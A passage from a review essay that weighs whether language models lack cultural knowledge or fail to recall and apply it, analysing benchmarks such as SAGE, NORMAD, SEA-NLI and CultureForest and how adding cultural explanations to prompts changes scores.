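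Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these effects for 13 languages and about 80 models. They took cultural questions from regional exams and similar local sources, translated them into English, and compared each model's results in the two languages. They then made the same comparison on general questions that require no local knowledge. The difference on general questions estimates how much better the model handles English, and subtracting it from the difference on cultural questions leaves an estimate of the local language's advantage in reaching cultural knowledge:

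> knowledge gap = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on general questions)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Raw accuracy would distort it, because the two sets of questions aren't equally hard and a given change in ability moves a score near 50% more than a score near 90%. The researchers therefore used an item response model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ* for every combination of language and question set. The probability of a right answer is:

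> P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The gaps are differences in *θ*. A question has the same *b* in both languages, assuming translation doesn't make it easier or harder.

On general questions, the average gap was −0.79, and no model did better in the local language. On cultural questions, the results were mixed. After the subtraction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

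The averages for Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least training text, show how the correction works. The gap was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, giving a knowledge gap of +0.95. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a cultural question correctly in English, we would expect its weaker command of Telugu or Nepali to lower that chance to about 23%. The measured gap lowers it only to 43%, so the model still does worse in the local language, but by much less than its general weakness would predict.

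The 98% figure is therefore less direct evidence than it may seem. Switching languages recovers answers the model was missing where the uncorrected gap is positive, but not in the Telugu and Nepali case. The positive gaps include most of the results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest models in the study. Models from Chinese developers had an uncorrected gap of +1.07 on Chinese questions, enough to raise a 50% chance in English to about 74% in Chinese. Every cultural prompt named the country in both languages, so Zhang and colleagues were measuring an effect beyond that of naming the country.

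Translation could account for part of the advantage. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so any loss in translation lowers scores on the local-language version of the general questions and the English version of the cultural ones. Both effects inflate the knowledge gap, as would training on some of the original exam questions, which the models may have seen. Native speakers rated the English translations of the cultural questions, and the researchers kept only the best, which limits the translation problem but not the effect of prior exposure.

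All five models that developers had adapted to a single language scored better on cultural questions in that language than in English. For the Greek and Polish models, the knowledge gap was also larger than the average for general-purpose models, which suggests that these models had gained cultural knowledge. For the Persian and Arabic models, the gap was slightly smaller than that average. The researchers infer that those two had mainly become better at the language, which would mean that better language skills alone can help a model use knowledge it already has.

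### Knowledge that appears when someone asks

In conversation, people often have to notice a cultural problem for themselves, without the cue that an exam question gives. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 3,060 handwritten scenarios covering 60 countries. One model plays a character who proposes something inappropriate, and the model under test plays a friend or colleague who has to respond. If the tested model goes along with the proposal, the other character asks whether it might be a problem.

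In one scenario, two students are choosing a gift for Emily, a Japanese friend who has just got into college. The provocateur suggests lilies, and GPT-4o agrees that they are beautiful and offers to add a card. When the provocateur asks whether lilies are a good choice for someone from Japan, GPT-4o replies that they can be associated with funerals there and suggests cherry blossoms or a bonsai tree. The question hints at a problem but doesn't mention funerals.

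This is close to the failure that graded injection is meant to detect. The scenario contains everything a person would need to recognize the problem, and the model recalls the relevant custom only after a prompt to look for one. Another language model scored each conversation on whether the tested model raised the cultural problem unprompted (awareness) and whether it stated the relevant custom (commonsense) or value:

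| Model | Awareness | Commonsense | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o's scores imply that in at least 16% of the scenarios it stated the custom but had not raised the problem unprompted. That minimum is uncertain because the judge agreed with human raters 88% of the time on each measure. Also, the provocateur eventually explains the custom if the tested model doesn't catch on, and the judge isn't instructed to ignore knowledge that the model merely repeats.

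GPT-4.1 and Llama show the opposite pattern, raising problems more often than they state the custom behind them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model avoided chrysanthemums for a Dutch friend because they are associated with death in China, apparently without knowing that they have a similar meaning in the Netherlands. So awareness partly measures a general tendency to object, and the difference between the two scores doesn't measure only unused knowledge.

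The behavior scores are harder to use. About half of GPT-4o's conversations scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. The paper describes a 1 as pursuing the goal while ignoring the other culture, but the judge's instructions define it as respecting the culture without fully achieving the goal. The judge presumably followed its instructions, so these scores support the claim that models fail to act on what they know only weakly, and less convincingly than the individual conversations do.

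### From country names to cultural concepts

Most of these hints identify the relevant country, but many cultural scenarios already do that. In the *yuan* item, the model already reads that Mei grew up in Chengdu, so adding "Mei is Chinese" would change little. The difficult step is to get from her remark about the train seat to the right concept among everything the model associates with China. Choosing a Turkish name after reading "I live in Turkey" is little evidence that a model can do this.

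Naming a country can also bring up the most obvious associations instead of the relevant ones. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for stories and other open-ended texts, naming the country made the texts more alike, and GPT-4o rated them as more stereotyped.

The type of knowledge matters as well. In the two-option test, stating the country removed a very different share of Gemma 2 9B's errors depending on the questions:

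| Questions | No country stated | Country stated | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 1.00 | 100% |
| First names | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Everyday customs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 52% |
| CulturalBench | 0.75 | 0.86 | 44% |

CulturalBench includes questions about appropriate behavior and shared identity, which are closer to what SAGE tests than a question about the location of Istanbul is. Stating the country still helps on CulturalBench, but more than half of the errors remain.

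In CAPRI's questions about times of day, Miao and colleagues asked whether a clock showed morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night. There is no official convention for this, and usage differs between countries. One cultural cue changed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answer from "evening" to "night" for users from nine of the ten countries. Because the shift was the same almost everywhere, it is not evidence that the model was applying knowledge of how each country divides the day.

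Values seem harder still. No model in SocialCC scored above 0.45 on them, even though Wu and colleagues chose only survey statements on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed. Models must state the value explicitly to score, so the results may understate what they know. Still, values with such high agreement are the easy cases, and in their survey comparison, Eriksson and colleagues found large errors when models had to estimate how much societies differ.

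There is therefore a strong case that models, especially large ones, know names, units and other settled facts about a country but fail to use them. A comparable hint for a concept like *yuan* would be to place the word above the scenario without defining it.

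## The view that the knowledge is missing and the prompt supplies it

As the *yuan* example showed, an explanation in the prompt can supply a concept the model never learned. This is also the simplest account of an injection gain, because it assumes only that the model can use what it reads.

Research on retrieval shows how large such gains can be. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on four-option questions about Latin American culture, drawn from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. They chose a small model because one that had already memorized the facts would have had little room to improve. Qwen2.5-3B scored 60% on its own, 76% with short statements extracted from the articles, and 93% with passages from the articles. Qwen3-14B's scores in SAGE also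 rise by a large amount at both steps.

The passages surely taught the model a good deal, since a model with 3 billion weights can't retain every detail of Latin American film and crafts. But Poulenard and colleagues judged what it had memorized from its 60% score alone. Some of its errors may have concerned facts it had stored but failed to recall.

### Two readings of the same scores in SAGE

Guo and colleagues themselves give the missing-knowledge explanation in an appendix, where they write that the Qwen models' steep gains suggest the models "may lack pre-trained grounding in global cultural concepts". This conflicts with their main conclusion, which treats high accuracy under strong injection as a sign of stored knowledge. Qwen3-14B would count as having that knowledge, because it finishes only 0.02 below GPT-4o in Chinese.

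What separates the two models is their starting score. Suppose that missing knowledge explains the whole gain, so that every stored concept becomes active and *a* is 1. Accuracy is then *k* × *u* at zero injection and *u* at strong injection, and dividing the first by the second gives *k*, the share of concepts the model has stored. For the Chinese items, the results are:

| Model | Implied share of concepts stored |
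|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% |

Missing knowledge can't fully explain these scores. If it did, GPT-4o would lack more than half of a set of concepts that scholars have written about, and LLaMA3-8B would know roughly twice as many of them as a larger model from a Chinese company. That is hard to believe, even without the doubts that later runs of SAGE raise about the zero-injection results.

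In the appendix, Guo and colleagues also list GPT-4o among the models that they say gain little because they already have the knowledge. But its gain of 0.50 in Chinese is larger than DeepSeek-R1's 0.45.

### Supplying facts about Southeast Asia

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that models lack cultural knowledge. Their benchmark uses natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second sentence says he bought a bedding item. The right label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

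The benchmark has 2,160 items about eight Southeast Asian countries, each in English and a regional language. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote them from Wikipedia topics, and 27 native speakers reviewed them. To remove items that a model could solve from wording alone, the researchers dropped those that two simpler models without regional knowledge got right. The hard set has 717 rewritten items, many of which never name the concept. The 17 models had an average F1 of about 83 on the normal set and 71 on the hard set. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones.

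The researchers then tried several additions to the prompt. A cultural persona names the culture the model should reason from, and a topic names the concept. A summary explains the concept, using text adapted from Wikipedia. They also asked for step-by-step reasoning, with and without worked examples. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored about 87 on the normal set and 77 on the hard set with the basic prompt, the changes in F1 were:

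| Added to the prompt | Normal, regional language | Normal, English | Hard, regional language | Hard, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Persona and topic | +0.6 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Persona, topic and summary | +2.8 | +4.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Persona and reasoning | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Persona, topic, summary and reasoning | −0.5 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.6 |
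| Persona, reasoning and examples | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The condition in the second row is close to placing the word *yuan* above a scenario without defining it. If the model had stored the concepts and needed only a cue, the name should have produced most of the gain. On the normal set, the name produced at most a quarter of the gain, and the rest came with the summary. This is good evidence that the summaries supplied something new, though many normal items already contain the name, so repeating it is a weak hint.

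The results on the hard set fit this explanation less well. That set is meant to require more cultural knowledge, so supplying the knowledge should help more. In English, the summary closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score on the normal set but only 7% on the hard set. A one-point difference in F1 on 717 items is also small enough to be noise. Perhaps the summaries often left out the fact an item needed, or the model had the fact and drew the wrong conclusion. Some answers may also be debatable, because selecting items that models get wrong also tends to select badly labeled ones.

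Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that models need cultural knowledge more than help with reasoning, partly because step-by-step reasoning usually lowered scores. They found that the reasoning made models look for matching words and answer "neutral" when they found none. In English, a version of Gemma adapted to Southeast Asia mislabeled 145 contradictions as neutral without reasoning and 214 with it. But reasoning also lowered normal-set scores by more than three points when the prompt included the summary, which contained the relevant knowledge, so its failure to help is poor evidence that the knowledge was missing.

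Their error analysis has a similar problem. They count an item as a "cultural knowledge deficit" whenever a model gets it wrong in both English and the regional language. These items make up 8% to 26% of the benchmark, depending on the model. But a model that knows a custom and misapplies it would also fail in both languages, so distinguishing missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge requires a separate knowledge check like the one in *CultureForest*.

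The effect of extra regional training is more informative. In English, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to Southeast Asia scored 4.0 points higher than its unadapted counterpart on the normal set and 5.5 points higher on the hard set. Better command of Thai or Khmer can't explain gains in English, so the training probably added knowledge of the region. The adapted models with 27 and 32 billion parameters scored within 0.4 points of their counterparts in English on both sets, which suggests the larger models already had most of what the training offered.

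Chomphooyod and colleagues allow for this possibility. They note that models were trained on large amounts of text, including Wikipedia, and that knowledge of Southeast Asia "may remain latent" until a suitable prompt draws it out. They also describe the summaries as helping models to "retrieve relevant knowledge". They therefore treat the same gain as a sign of both missing and stored knowledge, as SAGE does.

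### Giving small models a large model's knowledge

If small models lack cultural knowledge that large ones have, copying it into their prompts should help. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, using a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. They asked GPT-4o for if–then statements about daily life in five countries and had it extend them into chains of events. In one chain about breakfast in Indonesia, a person looks for food, has a meal of *lontong* (rice cake), chooses a side dish and orders from a *warung* (a small food stall).

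They then gave twelve models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, three-option questions about Indonesian and Arab customs. The prompt included either the five most relevant statements or one chain. On the Indonesian questions, statements in Indonesian raised average accuracy by 1.0 point and chains by 1.2. On the Arab questions, statements in Arabic raised it by 0.4 points, while chains lowered it by 1.2.

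These averages hide large changes in both directions. Half of the models started within two points of the 33% expected from guessing on the Arab questions, and the Arabic statements moved none of them by much more than a point. The other six did as follows:

| Model | No added text | Five Arabic statements | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.4 | 48.3 | +8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.5 | 45.7 | +8.2 |
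| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 59.6 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 48.7 | 50.8 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 49.3 | 37.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 57.3 | 42.9 | −14.4 |

Tonga and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the statements make up for small models' limited knowledge. They suggest that instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) benefit less because they already have more of that knowledge. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss of 12 or 14 points. The added text must have distracted or misled the two models with those losses.

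It is also unclear how much relevant knowledge the statements contained. The Arabic statements describe Egypt, while the test covers 13 Arab countries. Native speakers judged 83% of a sample correct but only 13% specific to Egypt. Some of the others may hold across the Arab world and still be useful, but many could describe things people do everywhere. The Qwen models' gains may therefore come partly from seeing examples in Arabic of the kind of inference the questions require.

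The chains helped more with writing. Human raters scored English stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt for cultural relevance on a ten-point scale, and adding one chain to the prompt raised the score in all nine combinations of model and country. The average increase for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.4 points. A story can benefit from any accurate local detail, not only the particular one usually required to answer a multiple-choice question.

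### Where knowledge is most likely to be absent

Retrieval tends to help most where a model's own knowledge is limited. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) found that adding web search raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. Without search, the model named Real Madrid as the country's most popular sports team, while the expected answer was "coffee", short for the club Ethiopian Coffee.

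Even this kind of gain doesn't always come from supplied facts. The researchers also tried a smaller collection of cultural texts, and in some settings the model answered correctly although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. In one setting, the only retrieved text was about Ethiopian sport in general, and the researchers suggest that it "possibly reminded the model" to avoid teams from other countries. Search did not significantly improve how culturally informed Gemini's stories seemed to people from the ten countries tested.

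A more direct way to look for gaps is to ask about everyday life without a scenario, so that the model doesn't have to work out which custom matters. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, did this for more than 30 pairs of languages and cultures, with questions such as when people in a region usually have dinner. Local people supplied the accepted answers. GPT-4.1's scores on short-answer questions included:

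| Culture | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Egypt | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 |

A low score in the local language may only mean that the model handles that language badly, a problem Zhang and colleagues had to correct for. This is probably true of Ireland, whose score rises by 19 points in English. Scores for Morocco and Sri Lanka stay low in both languages, which makes missing knowledge more likely. The scoring exaggerates the gaps somewhat, because answers had to match an accepted answer exactly, apart from differences such as accents and word endings. Questions on which local people disagree are also harder to get right.

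Researchers can come closer to measuring missing knowledge when they have access to the training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) looked for foods and clothes that a model had memorized as belonging to each of 110 cultures. The model had memorized at least one food for 97 cultures but at least one item of clothing for only 45. The number of memorized items rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the culture, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. This correlation is hard to explain if the model's only problem is failing to activate what it knows, although rarely mentioned items may also be harder to recall.

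For the strongest models, rarity seems to affect recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues tested storage by showing a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and checking whether it could supply the answer. Larger models had stored more. In frontier models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. Some of GPT-4.1's errors about Morocco may therefore be failures of recall. But this test covers only facts in Wikipedia, where, as Poulenard and colleagues point out, customs that people pass on orally or through craft are underrepresented.

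Models can also misrepresent a culture they know fairly well. *TALES* (2025) examined stories that models wrote about India. The stories contained cultural errors, but the same models correctly answered an average of 77% of separate questions about Indian cultures when asked in English. Accuracy was lowest in the Indian languages with the least training text.

The case for missing knowledge is therefore strongest for small models and for everyday practices in communities that have left little written text. Every concept in SAGE has at least one academic source, so the concepts are poor examples of such practices, though a model with 8 billion weights might still lack some of them.

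## The view that models misapply knowledge even when it is in the prompt

The errors that remain after strong injection are more informative than the gains. Because the prompt contains the concept, neither a gap in training nor a failure of recall can fully explain these errors. In the formula from the *yuan* example, their share is 1 − *u*, where *u* is how often a model uses an active concept correctly.

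On Guo and colleagues' Chinese items, the errors that remain after injection come to 9% for GPT-4o and about two thirds for LLaMA3-8B, which gained nothing from the longer explanation. Some of these errors may not be misapplied knowledge. A model can also fail after injection because the text omits a fact the item requires, because the model misunderstands the question, or because the answer key is wrong. Human scores under the same conditions help separate these causes. If people who read the same text miss as many items as the model does, the items are probably at fault.

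### Etiquette with the rule stated

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, ran a graded test with such a comparison more than a year before SAGE. Their test set has 2,633 short situations based on etiquette from 75 countries, and the model must say whether a character's behavior is socially acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one situation, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. The situations don't mention where they take place, and the prompt adds one of three contexts:

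- the country, here Egypt;
- the country and a general value, here appreciation of the host's effort;
- an explicit rule, here that leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation.

The expected answer is that Michael's behavior is not acceptable. A model has to recall the custom if the prompt names only the country, but if the prompt states the rule, the model only has to compare it with what Michael did.

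The best models scored 51% to 56% when the prompt gave only the country, and 59% to 63% when it gave the country and value. When the prompt gave the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, Mistral-7b-Instruct 81.8% and Llama-2-70b-chat 71.3%. People scored 91.6% when given the country and value, and 95.6% when given the rule.

The gap of about 30 points between people and models in the country-and-value condition is weak evidence of misapplication, because much of it could come from missing knowledge. The people were graduate students from India, China and South Korea who each judged 12 situations from their own country, while the models had to cover all 75 countries.

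The explicit rule removes that advantage. Two graduate students judged 480 situations. GPT-4 came within 8 points of their score, and the next best model was 14 points below it. GPT-4 had a different advantage, because Rao and colleagues used versions of it to write and filter the situations.

Even the 95.6% is an uncertain standard. In a separate check on 300 situations, Rao and colleagues showed crowd workers the situation, the rule and the intended answer, and the majority accepted the answer 87% of the time, almost exactly GPT-4's score. GPT-4 may have misapplied the rule in a noticeable share of cases or done about as well as the answer key allows, depending on which group is right about the key. Llama-2-70b-chat's score is too low to be explained by problems with the key.

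Another result supports the misapplication view more directly. Larger models did better on situations from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries, and Rao and colleagues report a similar pattern when the prompt states the rule and names no country. With these prompts, the models have the same kind of information for every situation. They may follow a rule less reliably when it conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give, though the answer key could also be less accurate for some regions.

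### Rules that do not apply

When the prompt states the rule, many of the models' errors are on situations where the right answer is "neither". Five of the better models averaged 42% on these, while people scored 98%. These situations make up 31% of the test set, so a 58% error rate on them lowers overall accuracy by 18 points, about as much as Mistral's total error of 18.2 points. GPT-4 must have done better than the average, because even if all its errors were on these situations, it would have got 60% of them right.

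One of these situations shows why they are difficult. Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives unexpectedly, and Alex offers the newcomer some of the meal. The rule in the prompt is that it is okay to compliment the food whatever one thinks of it. The expected answer is "neither", because the rule has nothing to do with sharing. Most people would agree with a model that answers "yes", meaning that Alex's behavior is acceptable. But the prompt tells models to judge by the given rule and infer nothing beyond it, so "yes" is a mistake about the scope of the instructions rather than about Mexican manners. Rao and colleagues suspect a general tendency to agree, since the models also did better on acceptable behavior than on unacceptable behavior.

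All of these models are old, but newer ones have a related problem. *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* (ICML 2026) builds on the NORMAD situations and tests 12 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Cohere families on three countries. Accuracy was 17.8 points higher when the prompt stated the relevant norm than when it named the country. Adding a rule that didn't apply to the situation lowered accuracy by 24.5 points.

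Graded injection can't detect this weakness, because the evaluator always supplies a concept that applies. A model that treats any supplied text as decisive could score well under strong injection and still answer wrongly when a search tool returns an irrelevant document. So *u* may overstate how well a model applies concepts in ordinary use.

### Three norms in every question

*CultureForest*, from June 2026, is the most detailed attempt to separate models' knowledge from their use of it. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries or regions and eight areas of life, including greetings, business and religion. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. NORMAD and the test set by Arif and colleagues also rely on this site, so a mistake or overgeneralization there could affect all three. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and human reviewers checked them.

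Each question depends on three norms, and its four options follow a fixed pattern. In an example set in Kabul, a young man who has been studying abroad greets his female cousin at a family engagement party:

| What he does | Uses the right hand | Avoids touching her after any handshake | Doesn't wink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Offers his left hand to shake | No | Yes | Yes |
| B. Offers his right hand, then touches her shoulder | Yes | No | Yes |
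| C. Raises his right hand and winks | Yes | Yes | No |
| D. Puts his right hand on his chest and greets her | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each wrong option breaks only one norm, so a model that overlooks any of the three norms may accept one. GPT-4.1 also added irrelevant details to the scenarios and gave the characters a well-meant reason for each violation, which makes the wrong options look less rude.

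The same question comes in three formats. In the easy format, the model chooses the best of the four options. In the medium format, it sees one option at a time and says whether the behavior is culturally appropriate, and the question counts as correct only if all four judgments are right. In the hard format, the model writes its own answer without seeing any options. A small model that the researchers trained as a grader then compares the answer with each norm. The average results over three attempts include:

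| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.3 | 3.5 | 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.4 | 0.5 | 28.0 |

Much of the sharp fall from the easy to the medium format comes from the scoring, which counts a question as correct only if all four judgments are right. If a model's four judgments are independent, the medium score is the accuracy of a single judgment raised to the fourth power. GPT-5.2's 53% then means that about 85% of its individual judgments were right. If each failed question contained only one wrong judgment, the figure would be 88%.

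A strong habit of giving the same answer would also be enough to explain the scores near zero, because a model that calls every option appropriate, or every option inappropriate, scores exactly zero. Flipping a coin for every option would earn 1/16, or about 6%, so Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini did worse than chance. The researchers rule out badly formatted answers as the cause and instead blame limited reasoning or knowledge.

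Some of the expected answers in the medium format are also debatable. The Afghan norm on physical contact allows friendly touching among friends and family inside the home, and the party takes place in a private home. Option B is presumably wrong because the guests include people the young man barely knows, but a careful reader could accept it.

A more general problem is that the medium format counts an option as inappropriate even if it breaks only norms that *CultureForest* itself classes as sometimes acceptable to break. The researchers asked three language models whether it is ever acceptable to break each norm, and discarded a norm if any model answered yes. They required each question to contain at least one norm that all three models classed as strict, but the other two norms can be ones that are sometimes acceptable to break.

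The hard scores are a poor measure of misapplication too. The grader labels an answer as satisfying a norm, violating it or being neutral, and neutral answers lose points. On the strict norms, GPT-5.2's answers satisfied the norm 66% of the time, were neutral 33% of the time and violated it only 0.5% of the time, so about 98% of the points it lost on those norms came from neutral answers. A model that advises the young man to put his hand on his chest and greet his cousin gives good advice, but the grader may still label the answer neutral on winking. Some neutral answers are surely evasive, but few answers apply a norm wrongly.

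### Checking what the model knows

The researchers test knowledge of each norm separately from the scenarios. GPT-4.1 rewrites each norm as its opposite, and the model under test gets credit only if it calls the original true of the country and the opposite false. A model that agrees with every statement gets no credit, though one that guesses at random gets credit for a quarter of the norms.

Let *K* be the share of a question's three norms that the model knows by this test. The researchers then split the model's overall accuracy by how much it knows:

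> P(correct) = Σ P(correct | K = k) × P(K = k), for k = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1

In words, accuracy is the average over the four levels of knowledge, weighted by how common each level is. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Norms known | Share of questions | Accuracy on those questions | Contribution to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| One | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
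| Two | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Three | 45% | 60% | 27.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 52.0% |

If this model learned every norm it was missing, and its accuracy on questions with three known norms stayed the same, its overall accuracy would rise from 52% to 60%. It would still get 40% of questions wrong for some reason other than missing norms, and the misapplication argument is based on these remaining errors.

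The actual analysis is coarser. It counts a question as "with knowledge" if the model knows at least two of the three norms, and as "without knowledge" otherwise. In the invented example, accuracy would be 56% with knowledge and 38% without. But the "with knowledge" group, which makes up 80% of all questions, includes the 35% on which the model lacks one norm. One missing norm can be enough to fail the medium format, so some failures in this group are still due to missing knowledge. Reporting only the questions on which the model knows all three norms would avoid this.

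All the top models did better with knowledge than without it. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy even though it knew the fewest norms among the top models, which the researchers take as evidence that knowledge alone doesn't determine performance. In the Qwen3.5 family, knowing the norms made almost no difference to models with 0.8 or 2 billion weights but a clear difference to those with 4 billion or more. The researchers conclude that the smallest models have relevant knowledge but can't use it.

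Guessing could explain the result for small models. A model that answered the knowledge check at random would still appear to know at least two norms on 16% of questions, and these correct guesses should not help it with the scenarios.

GPT-5.2's result could come partly from a tendency to answer "false". That would lower its score on the knowledge check, where it must call the original norm true, and raise its score in the medium format, where three of the four correct answers are "false". A model that is wary of generalizations about a country and strict about behavior would show the same pattern without being better at applying norms. The raw answers would show whether GPT-5.2 behaves this way.

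Models also answer some questions correctly after failing the check. In one case, a foreign businessperson in Nepal asks for a lower price after a senior manager has formally confirmed the deal. The relevant norm is that neither side pushes for more once both have agreed, but Claude Sonnet 4 could reject the behavior without this norm, because it would be bad faith in business almost anywhere. The model also mentioned hierarchy and loss of face, so it wasn't relying only on general principles.

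In another case, a Filipino woman leaves her mother's maiden name off a passport application. Qwen3.5-27B correctly recalled that the Philippine authorities require it, which is the norm she breaks. Either the check missed this knowledge or the model failed only on the other two norms, which weren't needed to judge what she did. "Without knowledge" therefore doesn't mean that a model lacks the fact it needs.

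### Supplying all three norms

*CultureForest* also tests adding the three norms to the prompt, which is its closest match to strong injection. Accuracy in the medium format rose for every model, and the top models gained similar amounts, so their ranking did not change. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the gain grew with model size at first and then leveled off. The researchers conclude that the main limit has shifted from having knowledge to using it.

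This conclusion depends on how many errors remain, not on how stable the gains are, and the top models still make errors with the norms in the prompt. But the added norms don't specify that breaking any one of them makes the whole behavior inappropriate. A model might notice that the young man touches his cousin's shoulder but still judge the greeting acceptable overall because he means well. It would then have understood the norm but applied a different scoring rule.

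A human score in the medium format would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. The reviewers judged whether each option satisfied or violated each norm, with instructions to go strictly by the norm. That is a narrower question than whether the behavior is culturally appropriate.

The wording of the medium format may itself cause errors. The prompt keeps the multiple-choice question about which option is best, shows only one option, and then asks whether the behavior is appropriate. In the passport case, Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning describes this structure as ambiguous and returns to it several times before the final answer.

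If models had the norms and only reasoned badly from them, more reasoning should help. For Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning lowered the medium score from 52.8% to 49.3%, but raised the share of questions it got right at least once in three attempts from 54.7% to 62.4%, so its answers became more variable but no more accurate on average. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps little because performance "may depend more on knowledge recall". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that models are limited mainly by how they use knowledge.

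Differences between countries also suggest that knowledge still matters. GPT-5.2's medium scores have a standard deviation of 9.3 points across the 53 countries and regions. With about 75 questions for a typical country or region, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points. A general weakness in applying norms should affect all countries about equally, so the extra variation probably comes from uneven knowledge or uneven question quality.

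The work on the automatic grader provides more direct evidence on misapplication. To test whether existing models could grade, the researchers gave them a scenario, a behavior and a single norm, and asked whether the behavior satisfied the norm, violated it or was neutral. This task requires no recall and no judgment about how serious a violation is. On the benchmark's own options, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. The human reviewers, who chose only between "satisfy" and "violate", agreed unanimously on 98% of their judgments.

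Real misapplication must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion weights improved from 57% to about 91% on the same task after training on similar examples. It probably learned how *CultureForest* assigns labels, such as when an action that isn't mentioned counts as satisfying a norm, rather than becoming better than GPT-5.2 at interpreting behavior. Not knowing these labeling rules would account for about half of GPT-5.2's errors.

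Misapplication also seems much less common when the task is simple. Arif and colleagues' three models chose the correct action from two options 93% to 98% of the time when the prompt gave the country and one true norm. The view is more plausible when several norms matter at once or a stated norm may not apply, and for small models that score poorly even with an explanation.

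## Does a short definition remind the model or teach it?

Weak injection adds a definition to the prompt, which gives both a concept's name and its meaning. For *yuan*, the name may activate knowledge the model already has, while the meaning may be new to it. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, both first appear at the weak level, where GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chinese items rises by 0.44. If the name produced most of the rise, GPT-4o already had the concepts but was failing to activate them. If the meaning produced most of it, the model may have learned them from the prompt.

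Psychologists had the same problem with human memory, and they solved it with reminders that don't contain the answer.

### Reminders that contain no answer

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, asked whether people who fail to recall a word have lost it or just can't find it. They called information available if it is in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They analyzed results from 929 high-school students around Toronto, who each heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The words were grouped by category, and the recording gave each category's name before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half of the students in each class then wrote the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, and the other half wrote them on sheets that listed the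 category names.

The category names helped most with long lists that had few words per category. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 16 words without the names and about 35 with them. Both groups had heard the same list and didn't know which test was coming, so they must have stored about the same amount.

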